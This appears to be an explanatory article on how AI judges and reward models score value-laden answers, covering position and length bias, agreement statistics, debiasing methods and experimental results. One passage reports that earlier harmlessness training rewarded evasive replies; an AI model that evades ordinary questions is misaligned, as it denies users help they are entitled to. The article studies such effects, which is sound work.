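# Self-preference, verbosity and cultural skew in AI judges of value-laden responses

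## How AI judges work and what bias means on questions of value

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges' verdicts to rank models in testing and, in training, to teach new models what a good answer looks like. Human raters did both jobs first and still do some of the work, but they are slow and expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call AI judging the dominant way of evaluating language models.

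A judge is easy to check when the question has a right answer, but many questions people ask chatbots have none. A value-laden response is one whose quality depends partly on moral, political, cultural or personal values, such as advice on whether to leave a marriage or a reply to someone who has lost their faith and has not told their family. Reasonable people rate such responses differently, so a judge that favors one kind of response is not obviously making a mistake.

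### One judging call from start to finish

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her widowed father can no longer manage alone. She lives four hours away and has a job she likes, and her brother will not help. She asks whether she should move home to care for him. Two models give competent answers that differ on what a grown child owes a parent. Answer A recommends moving for at least a year, on the ground that a child who can be there for a parent should be, and explains how to ask an employer for leave. Answer B offers a plan for paid help and regular visits, on the ground that she owes her father good care but not necessarily her own presence.

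The judge receives all this as one block of text. The standard early template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its opening instructions are to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question comes next, followed by the two answers, which are labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge has to write a short explanation and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The template doesn't mention duty, family or independence, so if the judge weighs them, it does so as part of assessing helpfulness.

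Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to a question about family duty. It writes that both give practical advice but the second is more respectful of the user's own life, and it ends with the letter B. A program keeps the letter and discards the reasoning. In a test, the model that wrote answer B gets one point and the other model gets none (a tie can count as half a point each), and a model's average over all questions is its win rate. In training, the program stores the question with both answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This record looks the same as one from a comparison in which the losing answer contained an arithmetic error.

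This is pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it, from 1 to 10 in the template of Zheng and colleagues. Pairwise judging becomes impractical as models are added, because six models make 15 pairs for every question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging scales better, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may drift when another model replaces the judge. The two answers to the daughter might well get an 8 each, which would hide a disagreement about values that a pairwise verdict would have revealed. In mathematics, the judge can also be shown a reference solution, but nobody has one for the daughter's question.

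Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 80 two-turn questions on topics including writing, coding and the humanities, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with the human vote 85% of the time on the first turn, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures did much to make AI judging respectable, but they concern general helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score.

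### From verdicts to training

A chosen-and-rejected pair cannot train a chatbot efficiently on its own, because the chatbot will go on to produce answers that no judge has compared. Developers therefore often put a reward model in between. A reward model gives any answer a single number. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual sequence for human feedback: people rank outputs, the developers combine the rankings, they fit a reward model to the result, and they adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning until it produces answers that score higher. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

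The fitting step commonly rests on a simple assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that A wins the comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores 0.8 higher than the other answer, its predicted chance of winning is about 69%. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, because only the gaps between scores matter. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. A trained reward model can also serve as a judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, describes how the model scores each answer separately and the answer with the higher score wins.

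In AI feedback, a model supplies the verdicts that people used to supply. The best-known version is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The constitution consisted of short principles in plain English, with 16 for a first stage of rewriting replies and a separate 16 for a second stage of comparing them. In the first stage, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They had the model criticise and rewrite its replies in light of a randomly drawn principle, then trained a fresh model on the results.

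In the second stage, the judging step, the new model writes two replies to each prompt. A separate feedback model is given the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the replies as options (A) and (B). The researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. If those probabilities are 0.28 and 0.12, they are rescaled to sum to one, giving a training label of 0.7 and 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the training loss for this soft label is lowest when the two replies' scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a hard label of 1 and 0, the loss has no minimum, so training on that pair alone would keep widening the gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first, its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they had to confine them to between 40% and 60%.

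They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and trained the assistant against it. The process therefore still relied on human preferences. It also relied on human choices, since the researchers picked the principles, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) report that commercial systems such as Claude rely on the method. They see its main merit in the written constitution, which people can read and argue with, whereas thousands of human votes leave the values behind them unstated.

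That merit is real, but it extends only to the wording of the principles. One of the 16 principles for comparing replies is to choose the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Such a person would tell the daughter to go home in one family and tell her that she need not in another. Because the principle doesn't settle which reply is better, the feedback model chooses based on what it absorbed in its own training, and the reward model then passes that choice on to the model being trained.

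### Three complaints that share a name

If a judge picks answer B here and similar answers in most similar cases, people who call it biased may mean that something irrelevant influenced the verdict, that the verdict was wrong, or that they or their community would have given a different one. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The order of the answers is the clearest example of an irrelevant influence. Suppose the judge picks the advice to move when that answer comes first, and the advice to stay when the researcher swaps the two. No view of what children owe their parents, traditional or liberal, supports both verdicts. A single reversal may be chance, or may mean that the judge rated the answers almost equally. But if the judge tends to favour whichever answer comes first, over many pairs and repeated runs, that is a defect by any standard. A researcher can establish this without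 an opinion on what the daughter should do, though the test doesn't show which verdict was better.

Verbosity bias and self-preference are harder to isolate. To show that a judge rewards empty length, a researcher has to add text that everyone would agree adds nothing. This is difficult in replies to a worried person, because a sentence of sympathy carries no information but may still be worth having. Self-preference is even harder to show, because two models write different texts, and a judge that favours its own answer may have written the better one. Experimenters can keep a text fixed and change only the name on it, but to compare real answers they need an independent judgment of quality, called a gold judgment. On a value question, this again raises the problem of whose judgment to use.

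A judge makes an error when its verdict conflicts with a known answer. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a man who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 as judge endorsed an answer of $295, although it got the sum right when asked separately. Value-laden responses often contain claims that can be checked in this way. If answer A misstated the legal right to carer's leave, a judge that overlooked the mistake would be making the same kind of error. But the recommendation itself has no known correct answer. Someone who declared that the correct advice is to move, and scored the judge against it, would be measuring how far the judge disagrees with them.

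Bias can also mean disagreement with people, in which case a study first has to specify which people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes the population of raters in its set-up, which might be all users in a region, women over 45, or licensed radiologists. A judge can agree closely with one pool of raters and much less with another on the same items, which is why some studies recruit pools in several countries. The choice of pool hardly matters where practically everyone agrees, as on gratuitous cruelty, but it may decide the result on a question like the care of elderly parents.

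Coyne adds that raters can have three different roles in relation to the system's designers. They may apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample entitled to decide. When the judge and the raters disagree, the meaning of the disagreement depends on the raters' role. The designers can side with the judge if the raters are only there to imitate them, but not if the raters have authority.

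Human ratings also reflect more than values. Guerdan and colleagues separate real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention, and both from the effect of forcing a choice. If ten raters all find both answers to the daughter perfectly reasonable but have to choose one, six might pick A and four B. The majority vote then becomes the gold label, and a judge that picked B is scored as wrong, although no rater thinks B is worse. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that did 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

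Some ratings may express no preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They propose testing raters for consistency over time, wording and order, which requires no correct answer, and they extend the argument to AI judges. They acknowledge that two raters can both pass and still disagree if one always reads "helpful" as informative and the other always reads it as comforting. Bai and colleagues had met a version of this problem. Their earlier raters, asked for the more harmless reply, had tended to reward evasive ones, so for the new comparisons, which were still labelled harmlessness, they told raters to prefer a reply that engaged with the question.

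Of the three complaints, only irrelevant influence can be proved on a value question without first choosing whose judgment counts. Strictly, this is true only for the order in which the judge sees the responses. Proving that length or authorship had an irrelevant influence requires some agreement about the quality of the responses.

### Agreement beyond chance

Studies that do compare a judge with people need a measure of agreement, and the obvious one, the share of items on which they match, flatters anyone who rates a lopsided set. Suppose two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "not acceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

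κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With an observed agreement of 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Counts make the low figure easier to believe. These are the same raters on 200 answers:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 165 | 15 |
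| Rater 1: not acceptable | 15 | 5 |

Each rater rejects 20 answers, and they coincide on five of them. Chance would have given two.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares failures across two companies' models on 7,763 cases. Over 96% of the failures of each company's models fall in a single category, so chance agreement is 93.0%. Raw agreement is 95.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.29.

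Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which in the worked case is 1 − 0.15/0.18, again about 0.17. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It can weight disagreements by size, so that an 8 against a 9 on a ten-point scale counts as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9.

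Both figures are less objective than the word "chance" suggests. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that expected agreement always comes from a model of how people would label if they had nothing in common. Cohen's kappa bases this model on how often each rater uses each label. For the same 200 answers, Gwet's AC1 puts chance agreement at 18%, and the result rises to 0.82; another coefficient fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.70. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the coefficient beforehand and to publish the raw agreement and label frequencies with it, which seems like the minimum anyone should accept.

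Raw and chance-corrected agreement figures may also cover different items. Norman and colleagues found that 21 judges matched human votes on the Zheng questions roughly 80 to 85% of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and they attributed the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But at that chance rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes items the human called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference. In the original data, GPT-4's agreement with people falls from 85% to 66% when ties and inconsistent votes are included. At a chance rate of one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

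A judge's high agreement with itself proves even less, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Low agreement among human raters is also not always a problem. Coyne argues that kappa and alpha suit raters who aim at one target, such as a fact or the designers' wishes, but not raters who represent a population. If that population is divided over whether the daughter should go home, a representative sample of it will have a low alpha.

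## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about a judge

To measure a judge against people, researchers must first choose the people. They could avoid that choice if they could find the judge's biases from its verdicts alone, which are easy to collect in large numbers. The natural approach is to add the suspected biases to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate their size along with the model's other parameters. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this works for position bias but fails for a preference for length or any other fixed feature of an answer.

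### Adding bias to the Bradley–Terry model

The plain model predicts each verdict from the gap between two answers' scores, and the extended model splits that gap into parts. If answer i comes first and answer j second,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b.

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is the value of a feature, such as 1 for padding and 0 for none. The weight the judge gives that feature is c, and its preference for whichever answer comes first is b. The total, g, is the log-odds that answer i wins, so 0 means an even chance.

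Ignoring position, suppose answer A has quality 1 and no padding, answer B has quality 0.5 and padding of 1, and the judge's weight on padding, c, is 1. B's total is 1.5 against A's 1, so B wins about 62% of the time. B would win just as often if the judge gave padding no weight and B's quality were 1.5, or if c were 2 and B's quality were −0.5. The same win rate therefore fits both a biased judge that prefers the worse answer and an unbiased judge that prefers the better one.

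Adding more answers to the comparison does not help. If we lower c from 1 to 0 and add 1 to the quality of every padded answer, all the predicted win rates stay the same. The verdicts therefore determine only the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. Collecting more verdicts measures the 62% more precisely, but both accounts predict 62%. A ranking based on simple win counts also converges to apparent quality, so any mistakes that padding causes remain however many comparisons the researcher collects.

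Position is different because a researcher can move an answer from first place to second without changing its text. Suppose the position bias b is 0.3 and B's apparent quality exceeds A's by 0.5, both in log-odds. When B comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 and it wins 69% of the time; when A comes first, B's log-odds are 0.2 and it wins 55%. The average of the two log-odds is the quality gap, and half their difference is the position bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons in both orders can separate the two quantities, but comparisons in a single order cannot. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that not every pair has to appear in both orders. If A precedes B in one comparison, B precedes C in another and C precedes A in a third, the quality gaps cancel and the log-odds of the first answer winning add up to 3b. These methods assume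 that each judge has one constant position preference, and they do not separate a taste for padding from apparent quality.

Forced choices hide ties in a judge's verdicts, just as they do in human ratings. Zhang and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can show how often a judge has no preference between two answers, so a researcher who wants to know has to let the judge answer that the two are tied.

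### What a debiasing program actually estimates

Xu and colleagues checked their proof on real verdicts from four open models, using 48 pools of answers with between 240 and 6,320 comparisons each. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted all the other numbers each time, and recorded how well the best fit explained the verdicts. If the verdicts carried any information about c, the fit would get worse as c moved away from its best value. In every pool the fit changed by 0.0000 nats, a natural-log unit of statistical evidence. The algebra guarantees this result, so the test confirms the proof but provides no information about the four models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no psychometrician would be surprised, but they object that machine learning researchers report debiased scores as though they had measured c.

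A program asked for c will still return a number, because it usually includes a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any verdicts come in. With the settings that Xu and colleagues use, and apparent quality φ already known for N answers, the estimate is

c = N·Cov(φ, x) / (N·Var(x) + 0.1).

For answers A and B this gives 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42, whether the true value is 0, 1 or 2. The formula treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with the feature as bias, then shrinks the result a little. This is sensible if padding and true quality are unrelated, but it removes real quality if they are related.

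To see how the correction performs when its assumption holds, Xu and colleagues built answers for which it was true by design. Each pool contained 30 overviews of the Moon, made of six statements each from a bank of true and false ones, and exactly five overviews were fully correct. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Independently of quality, some overviews had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. Fifteen judges compared the overviews, and the researchers counted how many of the five best came out on top. These are seven of the fifteen:

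| Judge | Pools | Estimated c | Share of best five found, plain model | Share found with bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

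Xu and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The finding about cheap judges is reasonably secure, although only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a significance test. The claim that the bias is absent in frontier judges is too strong. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one pool, and every estimate of the bias (c) in the table depends on the prior, so the values are useful only for comparing judges with one another. Some of the stronger judges ranked the answers perfectly even though their c was well above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had a c of 0.46, at which an elaborated answer would win 61% of its comparisons with an equally good plain one.

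The bias probably did no harm here because the weaker overviews contained false statements, which a capable model detects. The two replies to the daughter deciding whether to move home might contain no false statements, and then a mild bias toward elaboration could determine the verdict.

### Assuming that quality and the feature are unrelated

Outside such constructed tests, the assumption behind the prior often fails. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Nobody can compute that correlation from the verdicts, because it involves true quality.

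Public leaderboards rely on a related assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, LMSYS (2024) fits one strength for each model instead of one quality for each answer, and adds terms for length, headers and lists. Each model writes both long and short answers, so length varies while strength stays fixed, which makes it possible to estimate c. This requires assuming that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Arena, which runs the site, concedes that this may be false, since writing out a chain of reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control* applies the same method to emotional tone, and Arena similarly admits that a positive tone may itself be connected with quality.

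*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as its rival's. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. It evidently helps predict how Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on general questions, but those visitors may also prefer longer answers.

Using many judges replaces this assumption with another. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden factors that explain why judges' scores rise and fall together. They assume the strongest shared factor is quality and treat weaker ones as biases, which reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. But if most judges learned the same view of family duty from similar training data, that view could be the strongest factor they share, and the method would count it as quality. Zhao and colleagues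 suggest using a small set of human ratings where their rule may fail.

The prior requires an even more doubtful assumption when x represents a value. If x marks replies that tell the daughter to go home, treating x as unrelated to quality assumes that these replies are, on average, as good as replies that tell her to stay. Many people would disagree, some because they think the replies telling her to go home are better and others because they think they are worse.

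### Changing the feature while the content stays the same

A researcher can avoid assumptions about the correlation by writing each answer twice, once plainly and once with padding. The two versions have the same quality, so quality cancels when the judge compares them. Showing the pair in both orders removes the position term, which leaves log-odds equal to c. If the padded version of B beats the plain version 73% of the time, c is 1. Xu and colleagues applied this design to the same verdicts that had previously provided no evidence about c. The evidence rose from zero to 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content, and to 172.7 with 40. Tests of authorship bias can be even cleaner, because the text need not change at all. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shifted judges' scores by changing only the label that indicated whether the judge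 or someone else had made a selection.

The design depends on the two versions being equal in quality. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that one attribute changed, and found that it also corrected typing errors without being asked. They therefore rewrite each text a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites, so that both have had their errors corrected. This gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward separately from the attribute. With this correction, the apparent effect of length on several reward models shrank considerably. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite has changed only the intended attribute is still subjective.

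Some attributes can't be changed without changing the content. One of their film reviews called a film the worst and gave it a 2. GPT-4o's positive version called it the best and still gave it a 2. The problem is more serious with the answers to the daughter. To compare answer B with a version that upholds a duty to be present, the new version has to tell her to go home and drop the plan for paid help, which no longer fits. The result is different advice, and anyone with a view on the matter will think it better or worse than B.

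The two versions therefore no longer share a θ. The log-odds between them are θ(rewrite) − θ(B) + c, the same mixture of quality and taste as before. Rewriting the answer back cancels the rewriter's polish but not the change of advice, because the experiment is designed to change the advice. The researcher can recover c only by assuming that both recommendations are equally good, which presupposes an answer to the moral question. The experiment still measures the judge's overall preference, which is 0.85 in log-odds if the judge picks the go-home version 70% of the time. But the researcher can't tell from the verdicts how much of that preference is bias.

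Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something similar about people. They describe a person by what she wants and by a "planner", the possibly irrational process that turns her wants into actions. A woman who keeps her job may value her career and act sensibly on that value. Or she may want to give up her career and consistently act against her own wishes. Both descriptions fit her behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second, because it is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires a normative assumption that observation can't supply.

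### Adding human labels

Human verdicts, often called anchor labels, supply outside information about quality. Xu and colleagues tested their use on LLMBar, which includes pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately the more attractive one. When they fitted the length and format correction to human labels, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one group of such pairs and barely changed on ordinary pairs. They also propose a check that needs only a few trusted labels. It applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more labels, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials came from only 60 separate pools, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The check was also conservative, approving the correction in only 59% of the pools where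 padding really was irrelevant, even with 40 labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting a judge's scores for one model with error rates measured on another's answers can go wrong. Developers are tempted to do this because labels are expensive. Suppose 60% of model A's answers are good and 55% of model B's. The judge accepts 80% of good answers from either model, but it accepts 20% of A's bad answers and 40% of B's. It will therefore approve 56% of A's answers and 62% of B's. The standard correction subtracts the acceptance rate for bad answers from the approval rate, then divides by the difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad answers. With A's rates used for both models, it gives (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60% for A and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70% for B. The correction widens B's false lead from six points to ten.

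Fiedler found a confident reversal of this kind on real biology questions, where the judges told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. A judge that favors one value is likely to have the same problem whenever two models express that value at different rates, because it will overlook more faults in answers that express it. Each model would then need its own labels.

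Cai and colleagues use another method that needs only a few human comparisons. They collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, removed the position effects, and looked for the main directions in which the judges agree or differ. They then used the human comparisons to weight those directions. This assumes that human preferences are some combination of the directions, so the method would miss a consideration that matters to people but never affects the judges' scores. To allow for this, they give the human comparisons more weight when the judges' verdicts fit them poorly.

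Their human target is a single pooled set of scores, so the choice of raters matters here too. If most raters think a child should go home, the correction will push a judge that favours independence towards duty.

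## Experiments that change only the order or length of answers

Experiments that change only the order or length of answers largely avoid having to choose raters. Their results vary widely from judge to judge, and nearly all come from general chat questions, mathematics, stories and news summaries. There is much less evidence on moral questions.

### How a swap test works

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers in both orders. Over many pairs, the researcher counts how often the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, and how often it picks whichever comes second. Roughly equal counts suggest that the judge is inconsistent, while a clear surplus for one position is position bias.

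Some reversals would have happened without the swap, because many judges change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send every original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the swap, and call a judge biased only if the difference is above five percentage points even at the low end of its margin of error.

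Lukassen and colleagues also fixed a fault in CALM, the existing collection of bias tests they used as source data. CALM always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. They put the better answer first in half of the items.

### Recent results on order

The swap test used 439 questions on subjects from code to role play. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, all changed theirs. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, so developers have a reason to adopt them, which could bring back position bias.

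*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that position bias is now negligible in five somewhat older judges as well. Their scores were at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer and 0 means no net preference. But the test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that detects identical answers will call a tie, even if order would affect its choice between different answers of similar quality. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about real comparisons.

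Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on pairs of news summaries and found much larger effects. The table covers only the cases where a judge's verdict depended on the order. The last column shows the chance that the second summary wins when the two are equally good, ignoring ties, calculated from their estimate of each judge's position preference.

| Judge | Order-dependent cases | First slot gained | Second slot gained | Other patterns | Chance that the second of two equal summaries wins |
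|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 55% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 prefers the second slot so strongly that a single comparison of two similar summaries reveals almost nothing about them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also inexpensive but has almost no preference for either slot, so a low price does not by itself predict the problem.

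GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot here, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it favours the first. That study used 29 tasks with two strong answers each and ran every comparison 50 times. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the answer labelled A won the majority of trials on 21 tasks, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 tasks, well within the range expected by chance.

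Yagubyan describes A as the answer shown first, but also says that the order was random in each trial. It is hard to accept both statements, because GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in about 48 of 50 trials on the median task. If A was the answer shown first and the order varied, the judge could have been that consistent only by ignoring what the answers said. More probably, A stood for one particular answer, or the order stayed fixed. In either case, the 21 wins could simply mean that A was often the better answer.

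The study is more useful as a measure of noise. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the judge's most common verdict, and on one task 56% did (this can exceed half because judges could also call a tie). The study deliberately used close pairs, so these figures are higher than a typical test would produce. Even so, they show why a swap test that never repeats a prompt will count some noise as bias.

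### Order effects inside a scoring rubric

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, but it may still show position bias, because developers often give it a rubric that lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that picking a score from such a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on chat answers, stories and news summaries. For a five-point rubric, they listed the scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

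On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever score came last 31.4% of the time and whichever came first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%). GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout. All six judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the preference depends on the model, not on the rubric's layout.

Many rubrics also ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 on the five-point scale. A rubric for the daughter's question might ask about respect for family and respect for her independence, and its writer would have to put one of them first. The experiment did not include moral criteria like these, so it does not show how much their order would matter.

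To see whether these shifts affect decisions, the researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores in their usual ascending order and once with the average over all ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Position preference probably accounts for only part of this. A judge that reads the scores in one fixed order gives nearly the same whole number every time, so candidates will often tie, and averaging over ten orders breaks the ties. That would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whatever the cause, if a developer trains a model on the winning answers, the seemingly cosmetic choice of score order changes which answers the model learns from.

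### Padding and truncation

A padding test compares an answer with a longer version that adds words but no content. A truncation test compares a complete answer with a version that has some of its content removed. A judge that rates answers on content should rate the padded answer the same as the original and the truncated answer lower. Running only one test can mislead, because a judge that always chose the longer text would get every truncation pair right.

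Soumik used 50 padded pairs, in which the longer version was about 2.8 times as long, and 25 truncated ones. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter:

| Judge | Padding score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

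If there were no ties, Llama's score would mean that it chose the padded version 36 times and the plain one 14 times, which is a clear preference. Claude's would mean 22 against 28, a split that 50 tosses of a fair coin often produce. If Claude called many ties, its lean would be somewhat firmer, but on 50 pairs it is safer to say that Claude did not reward padding than that it prefers brevity. (One of Soumik's summary claims is that all five judges prefer concise answers, which the scores contradict.)

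On the truncated pairs, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude rewarded completeness without rewarding padding, so length alone doesn't explain their choices. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text in both tests, exactly as a judge that looked only at length would. Their results on the truncated pairs therefore can't prove that their preference for padded answers is about more than length, although Soumik takes them as proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score also counts against the earlier fifteen-judge survey's conclusion that frontier models have no verbosity bias, at least for the frontier models of 2025.

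Judges can also be biased against longer answers, and many tests would miss this. CALM pads only the worse answer of each pair. A judge that rewards padding will then make mistakes, but one that penalizes padding will pick the better answer even more often and look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added 500 items in which the better answer is padded.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a bias against length in several reward models. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. The first two averaged under 190 words and the wordy version 477. They measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length, but usually scored the correct answer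 higher when it was wordy. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

In mathematics, everyone can agree that the extra 300 words added nothing. That agreement is harder to reach on moral or personal questions, and none of these studies ran a padding test on them.

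### Close calls on moral questions

Researchers often say that order affects judges most when two answers are close in quality. If so, it should especially affect judgments of value-laden answers, because competent ones often differ mainly in the values behind them.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a constant preference for the first slot changes many more verdicts when two answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge gives the first slot an advantage of 0.3 in log-odds. If the answers are equally good, each wins 57% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. If one answer leads by 3 in log-odds, it wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 94% when it comes second. Lukassen and colleagues saw a matching pattern in their typed decision models, whose probabilities show how sure they were. In most of the bias tests, the irrelevant change mainly reversed verdicts that were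 already uncertain.

The best evidence on moral questions comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). It covers 1.35 million answers from ten models, in 23 configurations, to 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. The models gave their own verdicts rather than scoring others' answers, so the results apply to AI judges only by analogy.

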